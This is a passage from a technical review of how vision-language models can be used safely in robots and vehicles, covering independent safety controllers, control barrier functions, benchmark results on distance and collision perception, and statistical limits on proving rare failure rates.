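1. The VLM finds the hand in the camera image and returns 0.6 metres. The formula allows 0.13 m/s at that distance, so the planner requests 0.13 m/s towards the hand.
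2. A safety-rated sensor measures 0.45 metres to the nearest part of the worker's body and sends this to the safety controller. The VLM cannot change the measurement or the controller's settings.
3. The safety controller applies the formula to 0.45 metres. The result is negative, so it sets the speed limit to zero.
4. The controller blocks the planner's command and orders a stop.
5. Sensors in the joints report the arm's actual speed. If the arm does not slow down as expected, the controller cuts the power and the brakes engage.
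6. The sensor measures again. It does this many times a second, without waiting for the VLM's next answer.

If the two distances were swapped, the planner would request a stop and the safety controller would permit slow movement. The arm would stop, because the lower speed always applies, and the wrong estimate would only cause a delay. Averaging the two distances would be a mistake, because the average of 0.525 metres would let the arm move at about 0.04 m/s when it should be still.

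With these settings, the speed limit reaches zero at 0.49 metres, so the arm could never complete the handover. For the last half metre, the controller has to switch to power and force limiting, and it should also base that switch on its own sensors.

According to the survey *Physical AI* (2026), such a checker must have valid limits and respond in time, and the causes of its failures must be sufficiently independent of those that affect the model. It also needs fresh measurements with justified error bounds, corrections that the machine can carry out, and a fallback for when its calculation fails.

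### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function turns a limit such as "stay at least 0.5 metres away" into a condition on every command. Engineers choose a function h that is positive when the machine is safe and zero at the limit. For the arm, h could be the distance to the hand minus 0.5 metres. Each command then has to satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −α × h

where dh/dt is the rate at which the margin changes and α is a positive constant. With α at 2 per second, a margin of 0.5 metres may shrink at up to 1 m/s, and a margin of 0.1 metres at up to 0.2 m/s. At zero, it may not shrink at all. If the arm starts with a positive margin and always meets the condition, the margin never becomes negative.

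A safety filter uses this condition to correct the model's commands. At each step, it looks for the command u that minimises

‖u − u_model‖²

while satisfying the inequality. A safe command passes through unchanged, and an unsafe one changes as little as possible.

This simple version of h ignores the time the arm needs to brake. In June 2026, Parma and colleagues published a barrier function based on the separation limits of ISO 10218. They use

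h = d_min − C

where d_min is the shortest distance that would occur if the robot began a worst-case stop now, and C is the minimum permitted distance, 0.25 metres in their tests. The prediction includes the person's current acceleration, and the controller repeats it 500 times a second.

In simulation, the preferred controller could leave its planned path only within set bounds. It completed 789 laps at an average of 81% of its planned speed, compared with 41 laps for the conventional controller. It reached 93% of its waypoints, compared with 63% for the version that could swerve freely.

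The controller brakes as hard as it can when no safe command exists, and repeats the previous command when the calculation takes too long. The calculation took too long in 0.0004% of cycles, or about once every eight minutes. A repeated command lasts only 2 milliseconds, during which a person and a robot approaching each other at a combined 2.6 m/s get about 5 millimetres closer.

Parma and colleagues conclude that the method mathematically guarantees safety, but their test on a real arm revealed limits to that guarantee. When a person moved quickly towards the arm, h became negative while the arm was still moving towards the person, because the arm could not reverse fast enough. They suggest increasing C to allow for errors in predicting human movement, which would also make the robot slow down earlier.

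### A barrier with the wrong distance

Parma and colleagues tracked the person with a stereo camera and used a radar sensor as a check. If a VLM supplied a wrong distance instead, the filter would enforce the wrong limit. With the hand at 0.45 metres, the simple barrier's margin is −0.05 metres. If the VLM estimated 0.6 metres, the filter would calculate a margin of +0.1 metres and, with α at 2, let the arm approach at 0.2 m/s.

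Agarwal (2026), in *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, tested a safety filter that relies on cameras. A VLM names the object to avoid, a detector finds it, and a depth camera measures its position. The filter then keeps the gripper, wrist and forearm away from it. Over six simulated conditions, five of them with moving objects, the filter reduced collisions from 66% to 27% of runs. Any disturbance of more than 1 millimetre counted as a collision, so many were slight. The share of runs with recorded contact between robot and object fell from 54% to 13%. On a physical arm, contact occurred in 3 of 16 runs with the filter and 11 of 16 without it.

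Shifting the protected region by 5 centimetres removed about a quarter of the filter's benefit. When the object moved 5 centimetres and the filter kept using the old position, nearly three-quarters of the benefit disappeared. The VLM also named a wrong but plausible object in 6 of 624 runs, and the filter protected that object instead.

Better measurements would not have prevented every collision. In one condition, the filter reduced collisions from 46% to 22%, and to 18% when it received exact positions. The remaining collisions probably have several causes. The filter does not guard the elbow or upper arm, and it holds each command for a short time while the object moves. When it cannot find a safe command, it executes the model's original one, whereas a protective system should stop the machine.

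*Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2020) handles measurement errors by strengthening the condition so that it still holds under the worst error in the position estimate. In the simplest case, the filter subtracts the largest possible error from the measured distance. For a sensor with an error of up to 5 centimetres, a measured 0.6 metres becomes 0.55 metres. This works only if the error has a known bound. In the earlier calibration example, the 99% bound for a VLM's estimate of 0.6 metres was 0.25 metres, so the arm would stop at either distance.

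### Measuring instead of guessing

A developer can also have the model call software that measures or calculates the distance. In *Seeing Is Not Measuring* (September 2026), Grange and Glantz compared several ways of locating objects for a small VLM. The table gives the mean relative accuracy of the resulting distances.

| How the system located the objects | Mean relative accuracy |
|---|---|
| The VLM answered without tools | 46% |
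| Three weaker detection systems | 26% to 32% |
| WildDet3D, the best detector | 74% |
| The objects' true positions | 94% |

The VLM used the tools well when they had good data, so most of the error came from locating the objects. With WildDet3D, the average error was 0.48 metres, about half the error without tools but still far too large for the handover. One of the weaker systems was wrong by 10,187 metres in an indoor scene. A simple range check would catch that error, but it would not catch an estimate of 0.6 metres for a hand that is 0.45 metres away.

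The model also decided when to rely on the tools. If a detector failed to find an object, the model guessed from the images. On questions about direction, it skipped the tools in 23% of cases, even though the true positions were available. A robot would be safer if its control program called the tool itself, accepted only the tool's number and treated a missing result as "unknown". Even then, performance could be lower than in the test, because Grange and Glantz chose the clearest images using the objects' true positions, which a robot does not have.

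A depth camera measures distance, so the model doesn't have to estimate it from appearance. In February 2026, Gutierrez Maquilon and colleagues published a study of a model that tells emergency responders the measured distances. The simulated victim was 3.22 metres from the robot. With video alone, participants in one group estimated 2.64 metres on average, with a standard deviation of 0.94 metres. When they also heard measured distances, the average was 2.97 metres and the standard deviation was 0.12 metres. In the other group, when a model without depth data described the scene, the average estimate moved further from the truth, from 2.81 to 2.56 metres.

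That second group still rated its awareness of the situation significantly higher with the model's help. A description can make people feel better informed without improving their judgement, which is a reason for caution about giving them unmeasured distances. Everyone did the video-only test first, so practice may explain some of the changes in both groups.

### Choosing among approved settings

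Another design prevents the VLM from setting any physical quantity directly. SafeHumanoid, by Mahmoud and colleagues, only lets the VLM select one of 16 stored settings, each with a speed and 28 values for the stiffness and damping of the arm joints. A stiffer joint pushes back harder when moved out of position, while damping resists rapid movement. Mahmoud and colleagues tested the settings on the robot, compared them with guidance on contact forces and approach speeds, and discarded those that caused excessive force.

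The robot's own computer applies the latest settings 50 times a second, so it does not have to wait for the VLM. The system switches to a cautious setting if the connection fails, if no stored scene matches well, or if two match almost equally well. In six tabletop tasks, the robot became softer and slower when a hand appeared, including in a handover of a pin, which was not among the stored objects. The paper reports no contact forces or error rates for these tests, so they show that the method can work but not how often it fails.

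*Bridging Semantics and Physics with Constrained LLMs* (2026) applies a similar restriction to a robot that pours drinks. The language model can only request actions in a fixed format. Other software plans the motion and checks it for collisions before the robot moves.

A fixed menu of settings rules out extreme commands, but the model can still choose the wrong one. Nine of the 16 SafeHumanoid settings are for scenes with no person present. If the VLM overlooks a hand, the robot may use one of these and move too fast or too stiffly. An independent sensor could block those settings whenever someone is within reach.

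### Warning remote staff

Avride, a company that operates hundreds of delivery robots, uses a VLM only to alert people. According to *Context is king* (Nefedov, 2026), each robot sends a camera snapshot to the cloud every few seconds after blurring faces and number plates. The VLM looks for situations such as a crime scene or fresh cement that resembles ordinary pavement. If it flags one, a remote assistant checks the live video. The robot's own sensors and software control its movement, because driving from the cloud would make safety depend on the connection and its delay.

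A false alarm takes some of the assistant's time. If the method misses a hazard, the robot still has its usual protection, as long as the company has not relaxed that protection because it expects a warning. The method works best for hazards that are visible from some distance, because a robot moving at 1.5 m/s travels 7.5 metres in five seconds, before the assistant has opened the video. Nefedov, who runs Avride's delivery business, gives no figures for missed hazards or false alarms.

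### A dual-channel prototype

An independent channel that uses cameras and AI would need its own safeguards. *LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype intended to meet PL d and Category 3 of ISO 13849. In Category 3, a single fault must not disable the safety function. The prototype has two small computers, each of which detects people in camera images and can order a stop. The computers also monitor each other's voltage and regular "heartbeat" messages.

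The prototype divides the workspace into three zones, in which the robot stops, slows down or works at full speed. A language model helped turn the standard's text into a formula for the required distance, subject to checking by engineers. The model takes no part in decisions while the robot is running.

The delay from image to decision averaged 35 to 40 milliseconds, and the longest in 10,000 cycles was 58 milliseconds. A person walking at 1.6 m/s covers about 9 centimetres in 58 milliseconds. But 10,000 cycles take only about six minutes at the average delay, so a slower cycle could well occur during a full day's work.

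In fault tests, the system detected a frozen AI processor in 2 milliseconds and a voltage drop in 38 milliseconds. It took 2 seconds to detect a camera fault because the researchers had set a long threshold to avoid false alarms. The other computer has to protect the worker during those 2 seconds, and also during the restart after the most serious faults, which takes about 40 seconds.

These tests do not measure how often the system overlooks a person or misjudges the distance. Both computers have the same design, so they could make the same mistake. The researchers do not claim full certification. They designed the system to aim for PL d, but to show that it achieves this, they would also need a failure-rate calculation, evidence of how they developed the software and proof that the camera system detects people reliably.

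### Hazards that a distance sensor cannot detect

A laser scanner can measure the distance to a cup but cannot detect that the cup is full of boiling water. It also cannot distinguish fresh cement from safe pavement of the same shape and height. *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation* (2024) gives the example of a robot carrying a cup of water over a laptop, where the arm can keep well clear of the laptop and still ruin it by spilling the water.

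*Updating Robot Safety Representations Online from Natural Language Feedback* (2024) describes a test in which a robot that relied on its map avoided physical obstacles but not an area marked with caution tape. A planner that also received a verbal instruction avoided the taped area but hit obstacles. Only a safety controller that combined both kinds of information avoided both the obstacles and the taped area.

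In *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots*, Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues (2026) used a VLM to infer safety rules from camera images. A rule might be to avoid the area around a wet-floor sign or the space between traffic cones. The VLM does not have to estimate distances, because other software finds these objects, a depth camera places them on a map, and a barrier function keeps the robot out of those areas.

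The researchers deliberately sent robots towards such hazards. A filter that only avoided obstacles prevented none of the violations, but with the VLM's rules the system prevented 93% in simulation and 87% on a real robot. Most failures on the real robot came from errors in locating the hazards. In simulation, the VLM sometimes recognised a hazard too late. It took about 4 seconds per answer, long enough for a robot moving at 1 m/s to travel 4 metres.

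This is a large improvement for hazards that otherwise have no protection, but it falls far short of what machinery standards require of a safety function. The paper's probabilistic guarantee covers 90% of journeys, while the minimum coverage for a typical industrial robot allows about one miss in 4 million.

The model's output can still be useful if it is only allowed to add restrictions. If the VLM recognises hot liquid, the controller lowers the speed limit. If it classifies a cup as empty, the ordinary limits for people and obstacles still apply. A mistake then cannot weaken the protection the sensors provide, though an unrecognised hot drink is still dangerous.

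Designers can reduce that remaining risk with cautious defaults, such as treating every open cup as hot until a temperature sensor shows otherwise. They can also change the surroundings to make an accident less likely or the hazard easier to detect. A lid makes a spill less likely, and a laser scanner can detect a solid barrier around wet cement.

### Shared causes of failure

A second channel helps much less if it fails at the same time as the first. Suppose each channel misses a person in one of every 1,000 cases. If the misses are independent, both channels miss the person in one case in a million. If a tenth of the misses have a cause that affects both channels, both miss the person in about one case in 10,000, a hundred times as often.

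If a planner and a collision monitor share a camera, a single fault can make both fail. Yang and colleagues describe a hypothetical robot whose camera mount shifts after an impact, so that an obstacle appears farther from the planned path than it is. The planner chooses a route too close to the obstacle, and a collision monitor that uses the same estimate may accept it. As the robot turns, the obstacle leaves the camera's view, and the robot can no longer correct the error. A proximity sensor on a different mount could still trigger a stop.

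Separate sensors can also fail from a shared cause. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) points out that a calibration fault can shift positions while each sensor still appears healthy, and that software can freeze or delay data before the system combines them. Engineers therefore need to separate the sensors' mounts, power supplies, computers and software as far as possible. According to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), using sensors that work on different principles can often reduce the common causes of poor performance but cannot eliminate them. For the handover, a radar or laser sensor would be a better check on the VLM than a second camera with another VLM.

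### Protection that gets in the way

If the safety channel stops the arm every few minutes, workers may shrink the protected zone or bypass the sensor. Slowing the arm gradually, as Parma and colleagues do, avoids many of these stops and keeps the safety limit in place.

A safety filter's corrections can also prevent the model from finishing its task. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Intervention-Robust VLA*, placed a stationary obstacle in the path of an arm controlled by a vision-language-action model (VLA). Without a filter, models trained on ordinary data hit the obstacle in every run. The filter prevented every collision, but one model then completed only 5% of its tasks and another 40%, because the corrections moved the arm into positions that the training data hardly covered.

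Models retrained on the same number of demonstrations, but with more varied paths, completed 65% to 90% of the tasks, still without collisions. When the researchers removed the filter from one of these models, it collided in 20% to 35% of runs with familiar obstacles and in at least half of runs with new obstacles. Better training therefore let the models complete more tasks with the filter on, but the filter was still needed to prevent collisions.

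Factories can also lock the safety settings and record every change. If unnecessary stops remain a problem, a more precise safety sensor can allow a smaller protected zone. Letting the VLM override a stop it classifies as unnecessary would make the worker's safety depend on its distance estimate again.

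## What do present tests leave unproved?

Most published safety tests of VLMs check whether a model recognises a danger, lists the right objects or plans a sensible path. Few check distance estimates in metres, and none of the tests below is large enough to show that dangerous errors are as rare as a safety function requires. If a model answered all 1,308 questions in a test correctly, a robot that queries the model once a second could still get about eight wrong answers an hour.

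### Recognising a collision

TouchSafeBench, the benchmark in *Probing Collision Grounding in Vision-Language Models for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration*, comes closest to the example of the robot arm and the worker's hand. It has 2,940 simulated episodes in 49 indoor scenes. In some, a mobile robot follows a walking person, and in others the two move objects around the same room. The simulator records every contact, so nobody has to judge collisions by eye.

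The test shows a VLM three moments from an episode and sets one of two tasks. The first is to identify whether the robot is operating safely, touching its surroundings or touching the person. The second is to predict whether either kind of collision is about to happen. Each task has 450 clips, divided equally among the three possible answers. The clips for an imminent collision with a person come from 0.17 to 0.67 seconds before contact, so a correct answer that took a second would come too late.

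The main score is Macro-F1. For each of the three answers, precision is the share of times the model is right when it gives that answer, and recall is the share of real cases it finds. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro-F1 is the average of the three F1 scores. A model that always answered "safe" would have an F1 of 50% for that answer and zero for the other two, so its Macro-F1 would be 17%.

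The tests covered GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 with various combinations of cameras and depth images. GPT-5.5 with four ordinary camera views had the best result on the first task, 56.2%. Its F1 was 72.6% for contact with the person, 52.9% for safe operation and 43.1% for contact with the surroundings. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best result on the second task, 51.2%. A human expert with the four camera views scored 74% and 75% on the two tasks, so the clips are difficult for people too, but the models missed a good deal that the images show.

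With all four views, GPT-5.5 gave false collision warnings in 74% of near misses, compared with 22% for the expert. When it had just the cameras on the robot's arm and the person's head, adding measured depth images raised its score on the first task only from 50.9% to 51.4%.

Neither task grades a distance estimate, but a smaller test on real recordings did check distances. A wheeled robot moved among people while a motion-capture system measured its distance from a person wearing a camera. GPT-5.5 had to decide whether the robot was within 1 metre of that person. It was right in 52% of 50 clips, which is about chance. Its distance estimates were only 0.13 metres too short on average, but they varied so much that their correlation with the true distances was 0.24, where 1 would be perfect.

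In 8 of the 25 clips in which the robot was within 1 metre, GPT-5.5 gave no distance below 1 metre. Even a control program that flawlessly applied a 1-metre stopping rule to these estimates would have failed to stop in those eight cases. The model did follow its instructions, since its decision matched its own distance estimates in 49 of the 50 clips. The 8 in 25 figure is not a reliable error rate, because there were so few clips and the camera was on the person rather than the robot, but it shows that dangerous errors also occur with real images.

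### Answers that barely depend on the image

A correct answer is weak evidence if the model would have given it without the image. *Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?* (Gangisetty, Singh and Jawahar, 2026) examined this problem with six small open models and yes-or-no questions, such as whether the driver should turn on the headlights. The test has 26,788 questions about 520 images.

When the researchers replaced the image with a blank one, the models often still gave confident driving advice instead of saying they could not see the road. When the researchers added fog, rain or snow to clear scenes and repeated the questions, the answers changed in only 13% of cases for Moondream 2B, the least sensitive model, and in 39% for PaliGemma 3B, the most sensitive.

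Gangisetty and colleagues interpret these low shares as a failure to use the image. That is plausible for Moondream, but nobody knows what the right share would be. Fog should change a model's answer about headlights but not its answer about whether there is a traffic light ahead. A more informative measure would be how often the models changed an answer that should have changed.

All six models were more accurate at night than on clear days, which supports this interpretation more directly. Moondream's accuracy was 80% at night but 37% on clear days. Many of the questions are about precautions that are sensible in the dark, so a model that habitually answers "yes" does well at night.

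In *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, Zhang (2026) tested six open models on three sets of general images, blurring only the part of the image that each question was about. The output stayed almost unchanged in 40% to 97% of cases. Using 83 of these cases, Zhang trained a simple classifier on the output of each model's image-processing part. The classifier could distinguish blurred images from clear ones with 72% to 79% accuracy, so information about the blur had reached the model, but the blur changed the model's most likely next piece of text in only 2% to 11% of cases.

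A model can ignore the image and still answer correctly. For one model, the fifth of answers least sensitive to the image had a higher error rate than the most sensitive fifth on one benchmark (10.5% versus 0%), but a lower one on another (15% versus 25%). Engineers therefore need to test accuracy separately from sensitivity to the image. To check whether a distance estimate depends on the worker's hand, they could erase the hand from the image and ask again. If the model still reports 0.6 metres, its first estimate may not have come from the hand either.

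### The right objects at unknown distances

*Towards Systematic Qualification of Vision-Language Models for Automotive Perception Systems* (Mahawatta Dona, Rokanas and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test that a VLM should take before it is used in a vehicle. People labelled the objects in 1,000 images from nuScenes, a collection of driving recordings. Three VLMs then listed the objects they could identify, and software compared their lists with the labels.

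| Model | Completely correct lists | Objects overlooked | Objects invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5-preview | 28.7% | 1,591 | 252 |
| GPT-4o | 22.9% | 2,123 | 154 |
| LLaVA | 7.8% | 2,862 | 1,418 |

All three models missed more objects than they falsely reported, and missing an object is the more dangerous error for a car. The models are at least one generation old, so we can learn little about current ones from these percentages. The procedure is still useful because it always gives the same answers the same score and works with any model.

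The procedure checks which objects are present and how many, not how far away they are. A model that correctly listed a pedestrian would get the same credit whether it would have estimated the distance as 10 metres or 40. The instructions also told the models and the human labellers to ignore pedestrians on pavements, so a child about to step into the road would not count. All the images show Boston in daylight.

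Mahawatta Dona and colleagues also tried a check that could run while the car is driving. LLaVA described each image five times, and GPT-4o judged whether the later descriptions supported the first. The check accepted 62 of the 1,000 answers, 57 of them correct, and rejected 633 correct answers. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on correct and incorrect answers, was 53%, barely better than guessing. These figures need caution because they imply that LLaVA gave 690 correct answers, while the main test found only 78 completely correct lists. The VLMs were also slow, taking about six seconds to respond, in which time a car at 50 km/h travels about 83 metres.

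*A Comparative Evaluation of Large Vision-Language Models for 2D Object Detection* (Zhou, Ding and colleagues, 2026) went further by testing how well models locate each object in an image. It compared ten VLMs with two specialised detectors at drawing boxes around objects in PeSOTIF, a set of 1,126 frames chosen for conditions that concern SOTIF, such as snow, glare and overturned trucks.

The best VLM, Gemini 3, scored 0.695 on mAP50, where 1 is perfect, and beat both detectors. Under this measure, a box is correct if the area it shares with the true box is at least half of the area the two cover together. On an average over stricter overlap requirements, Gemini 3 scored 0.407 and the detector RT-DETRv4 scored 0.420. The VLM was therefore better than both detectors at finding objects in difficult conditions, but slightly less precise than RT-DETRv4 in drawing boxes around them.

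A bounding box can count as correct in a test and still give the wrong distance. If a box covers only the upper half of a child, its overlap with the true box is half of their combined area, which can be enough to count as correct. But the distance formula is Z = f × H / h, where h is the object's height in the image. If software used the height of that box as h, it would place the child twice as far away as they are.

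Zhou and colleagues drew ruler marks along the edges of each image they gave the VLMs. Without the marks, Gemini 3's mAP50 fell from 0.695 to 0.525. The higher score therefore applies to the model together with its prompt and ruler marks, and a developer who removed the marks would need to repeat the test.

### Noise limits for a driving model

A vision-language-action model may not output a distance, so researchers test the path it plans. In *When and How Severely*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) tested the driving model Alpamayo R1 on images from 1,996 recorded drives. They altered the images from each drive in eight ways: four levels of random camera noise, two levels of fog, one setting that made the images too dark, and one that made them too bright. This gave 15,968 combinations of drive and alteration.

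For each driving situation, the study looked for the highest noise level at which the average path error was less than 15% above normal. It also examined cases in which a disturbance changed the model's written explanation of its decision, sorting them into six bands by how much the planned path changed and counting the two highest bands as severe.

| Situation | Drives | Highest acceptable noise level | Severe share |
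|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping in lane | 213 | 50 | 2.9% |
| Following a vehicle | 475 | 50 | 3.0% |
| Passing | 177 | 70 | 3.3% |
| Turning right | 40 | 70 | 6.8% |
| Intersection | 344 | 70 | 8.8% |
| Stop signal | 302 | 70 | 11.8% |

The highest noise level tested was 70. A single limit of 50 for all driving, which the overall average suggests, would hide differences between driving tasks. The model tolerates more noise at stop signals than when following a vehicle, but the share of severe errors is about four times as high at stop signals. Priyadershi and Frtunikj suggest that a stop sign's strong contrast keeps it visible through noise, but that a mistake about it can make the vehicle drive on instead of stopping. Following a vehicle requires continuous distance estimation, which noise disrupts at lower levels. A safety limit for distance estimates may therefore also need to depend on what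 the vehicle is doing.

The limits are uncertain. When the researchers resampled the drives, the 95% interval for the lane-keeping limit covered the entire range tested, from 10 to 70. The limits are also based on the average path error, which can hide rare large errors. The car never drove any of these paths, so "severe" refers to a large change in the planned path, not a collision.

### Conditions outside the tests

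#### Rewording and repetition

TouchSafeBench reworded its prompt without changing the meaning and reran GPT-5.5 on 120 clips from each task. The answer changed for 14% of clips in the first task and 8% in the second. Repeating the original prompt word for word changed about 11% and 10% of answers, so the rewording made little difference beyond the model's ordinary randomness. Taking the majority of three answers did not make the model noticeably more accurate.

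The small models in the study by Gangisetty and colleagues were more sensitive to wording. On questions about intersections in nuScenes images, they gave the same answer after rewording in only 55% to 61% of cases. In the weather test, five of the six models performed at about chance or worse when a question contained "not".

A manufacturer can remove much of this problem by settling the wording of the question before testing. The problem remains if the question includes a worker's spoken instruction or if a developer later edits the prompt.

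#### Weather and cameras

*UrbanGround* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models in a simulated copy of Hong Kong. Claude Opus 5 answered 79% of questions about its surroundings correctly in clear daylight, 71% in rain, 70% at night and 66% at dusk. Most of the other models also did worse at dusk than at night. Tests run only at noon and midnight would have missed the worst conditions for Opus 5.

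Newer benchmarks test distance estimates under varied conditions. *SpaceDG* (2026) includes questions about distances in metres in degraded images. *OmniSpace* (2026) uses recordings from vehicles with different camera arrangements, such as five, six or seven cameras. It has 250 distance questions, 50 from each source. An error that occurs in 1% of cases would probably not appear in a set of 50 questions.

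#### Closed-loop effects

In most of these tests, a model's answer has no effect on the next image. On a real machine, the answer changes the movement, which changes what the camera sees next. Engineers call this a closed loop. If the robot arm underestimates the distance to a hand, it stops early and can look again, but if it overestimates the distance, it moves closer, and the gripper may block the camera's view of the hand.

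*UrbanGround* is a closed-loop simulation. Claude Opus 5 had the best results on questions about its surroundings, but its collision rate was 87.5% when it had to walk among moving pedestrians. The rates for all 12 models ranged from 76% to 90%. Ju and colleagues also describe GPT-5.5 getting stuck at an obstacle in the middle of a road and repeatedly trying to move forward.

These rates do not predict how often a commercial robot would hit people, because the models had no depth sensor and no independent safety channel. But the simulation made the task easier by pausing while a model worked out its answer, so delays had no effect.

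#### Model updates

An update can improve a model on one test and make it worse on another. In the same study, Claude Opus 5 answered more questions correctly than the older Opus 4.6 (79% versus 71%) but reached fewer nearby destinations (49% versus 75%). An engineer who tested the update only with questions would have missed that decline.

If a supplier updated the model on its servers without telling anyone, nobody would run even that check. The old version may also be unavailable for comparison. Zhou and colleagues could not test how Grok 2 performed without the ruler marks because it had been discontinued by then.

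### What a perfect score would prove

No test of ordinary size can rule out rare large errors. Suppose a model has a probability p of giving a wrong answer, and the trials are independent. The chance that it gets all n answers right is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the 95% upper bound on p, we look for the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

When p is small, the natural logarithm of 1 − p is approximately −p, so

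p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The table applies it to tests of several sizes, as if a model had made no errors.

| Trials without an error | A test of this size | Error rate still possible | Errors per hour at one estimate per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | One source of recordings in *OmniSpace* | 6% | 216 |
| 450 | One task in TouchSafeBench | 0.67% | 24 |
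| 1,308 | ViewDiag | 0.23% | 8 |
| 15,968 | The noise tests of Alpamayo R1 | 0.019% | 0.7 |

These are upper bounds, so the real error rates could be much lower. But no model has come close to a perfect score on these tests, and every error raises the bound, to about 4.7/n with one error in n trials and about 17/n with ten. Conformal prediction also needs large samples for rare errors.

The same reasoning works for hours of operation. If dangerous failures occur at a constant rate λ, the chance of none in T hours is e^(−λT). Setting this to 5% gives

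T ≈ 3 / λ

A manufacturer would need about 3 million hours without a failure to show fewer than one dangerous failure in a million hours, the upper limit for PL d. That is 342 years for one robot, or 125 days for 1,000 robots running around the clock. If one failure occurs, the total rises to 4.7 million hours.

Even a robot that is safer than required could easily fail such a test. One that is twice as safe as required would have only a 22% chance of completing 3 million hours without a dangerous failure. A robot would have to be about 28 times as safe as required to have a 90% chance.

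ISO and IEC are still developing a standard on statistical tests of this general kind, though voting on the draft has closed. The draft, ISO/IEC DIS 24029-3, describes how to select and apply statistical methods for assessing the robustness of neural networks.

### Why related images prove less

The rule of three applies to independent trials, but test questions often come in groups. Bhat and Yamasaki built ViewDiag's 1,308 questions from 176 pairs of objects, so each pair appears in about seven questions on average. If a model misjudges the size of a sofa in one image, it will probably do the same in the others.

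A common correction divides the number of questions by a factor that depends on the size of the groups:

effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the average number of questions per group, and ρ is the correlation between errors in the same group. If ρ is 0, all 1,308 questions count as independent. If ρ is 0.5, they are equivalent to about 310 independent questions, and a perfect score would still be consistent with an error rate of up to about 1%. If ρ is 1, only the 176 pairs count as independent, and the bound rises to 1.7%, or about 61 errors an hour instead of eight.

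The 26,788 driving questions of Gangisetty and colleagues are an extreme case, with about 52 questions per image. If the questions were independent, a perfect score would still be consistent with a true error rate of up to about 0.01%. If each image counted only once, that limit would be about 0.6%.

Hours of operation can also be correlated. A thousand robots with the same model, in similar factories with similar workers, may complete 3 million hours without encountering anyone whose hands are unusually small. If the model has trouble with small hands, all 1,000 robots share that fault.

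The trials also have to represent the conditions in which the machine will work. Only 72 of ViewDiag's questions concern real rooms. Even if a model answered all 72 correctly and none of them were grouped, the rule would still allow an error rate of up to about 4% in real rooms.

### From wrong answers to dangerous failures

Most wrong answers do no harm. A distance estimate has to be wrong in the dangerous direction, by more than the safety margin, while someone is close enough to be hurt. Suppose the model gives eight wrong answers an hour, the most that a perfect score on 1,308 independent questions would allow. In an illustrative case:

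- Half of the wrong estimates are too long, which leaves four an hour.
- One in ten of those exceeds the margin, which leaves 0.4 an hour.
- A person is close enough 5% of the time, which leaves 0.02 an hour, or about one every two days.
- An independent safety channel misses one in 1,000 of these cases, which leaves about one every 50,000 hours.

That rate is much lower than eight an hour, but still 20 times the limit of one in a million hours. Each of the four shares also needs its own evidence. The calculation assumes that the shares are independent, which may be wrong. A hand close to the gripper is more likely to be partly hidden, and if that makes dangerous errors four times as common, the final rate is four times as high.

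Counting only large errors can make a test more relevant, but it does not reduce the number of trials needed. A model could have an average error of 5 centimetres in 1,308 trials and still write 1.6 metres instead of 0.6 once in 10,000 estimates. The test would have only about a 12% chance of revealing such an error.

### Ways to reduce the number of trials

#### Simulation

A simulator can run thousands of robots at once and stage collisions without injuring anyone. The difficulty is showing that the results apply to real machines. A failure in the real world either also occurs in the simulation or is one that the simulation misses, so

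real failure rate ≤ simulated failure rate + rate of missed failures

Suppose engineers recreate 300 real situations in the simulator and find none in which the simulated robot was safe but the real one failed. By the rule of three, the rate of missed failures could still be 1%. Engineers could lower that figure only by comparing more simulated situations with real ones, and even ten million more runs in the simulator alone would not change it.

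TouchSafeBench's simulation also covers a limited range of situations. It has only three human figures, and all of its collisions with the surroundings come from one of the two activities. The test on real recordings found similar weaknesses in the models, which gives the simulated results some support, but it had no physical contact and only 50 clips for each task.

#### Targeted scenarios

Engineers can focus tests on situations where they expect the model to fail. Suppose one in 1,000 people who approach the robot arm is crouching. Random testing would need about 300,000 approaches to include 300 crouching people, but engineers could stage 300 such approaches in a few days. If the arm stops every time, it fails for at most about 1% of crouching people. Crouching people would then account for at most about one failure per 100,000 approaches.

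The calculation depends on a rate of one crouching person in 1,000, which must come from observations of the workplace. It also covers only crouching people, so all the other approaches need separate bounds. Engineers cannot target hazards they have not thought of. Such hazards belong to the unknown hazardous area that SOTIF describes.

In noise tests of Alpamayo R1, Priyadershi and Frtunikj found that busy scenes were not necessarily the most sensitive, and they recommend looking at how much precision a manoeuvre requires. So a robot arm may need more trials of reaching past a hand at close range than of crossing a crowded room.

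#### Field monitoring

A company can run the VLM in its vehicles without letting it control anything, then compare its distance estimates with lidar measurements. A thousand cars each driving one hour a day would produce 3.6 million comparisons daily at one estimate per second. Many would be closely related, but they would include streets, weather and people that no test designer had chosen.

Testing the model in a car without letting its estimates influence the driving puts nobody at additional risk, but it cannot reveal closed-loop effects. To find those effects, the company has to let the model affect the car's movement, and then its errors can hurt people.

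Monitoring also has to detect the failures. If it detects only half, the company needs 6 million hours without a detected failure, instead of 3 million, to support the same claim. A comparison with lidar would miss cases in which both sensors fail to detect the person.

A fleet of 1,000 robots needs 125 days to collect 3 million hours, so if the supplier replaces the model every 90 days, no version will reach that total. The company could keep the old hours if the new version were similar enough, but the navigation results for Claude Opus 5 are a reason not to assume that it is. If the company freezes one version, the hours can accumulate, but the robots also keep that version's errors.

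## What would a convincing safety argument contain?

A convincing safety argument would specify where a robot may act on a distance estimate, how wrong the estimate can be before someone is in danger, and what protects people when the error is larger. It would also specify what evidence would disprove each claim. Existing standards support parts of such an argument for a vision-language model, but none covers all of it.

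### Building a safety case

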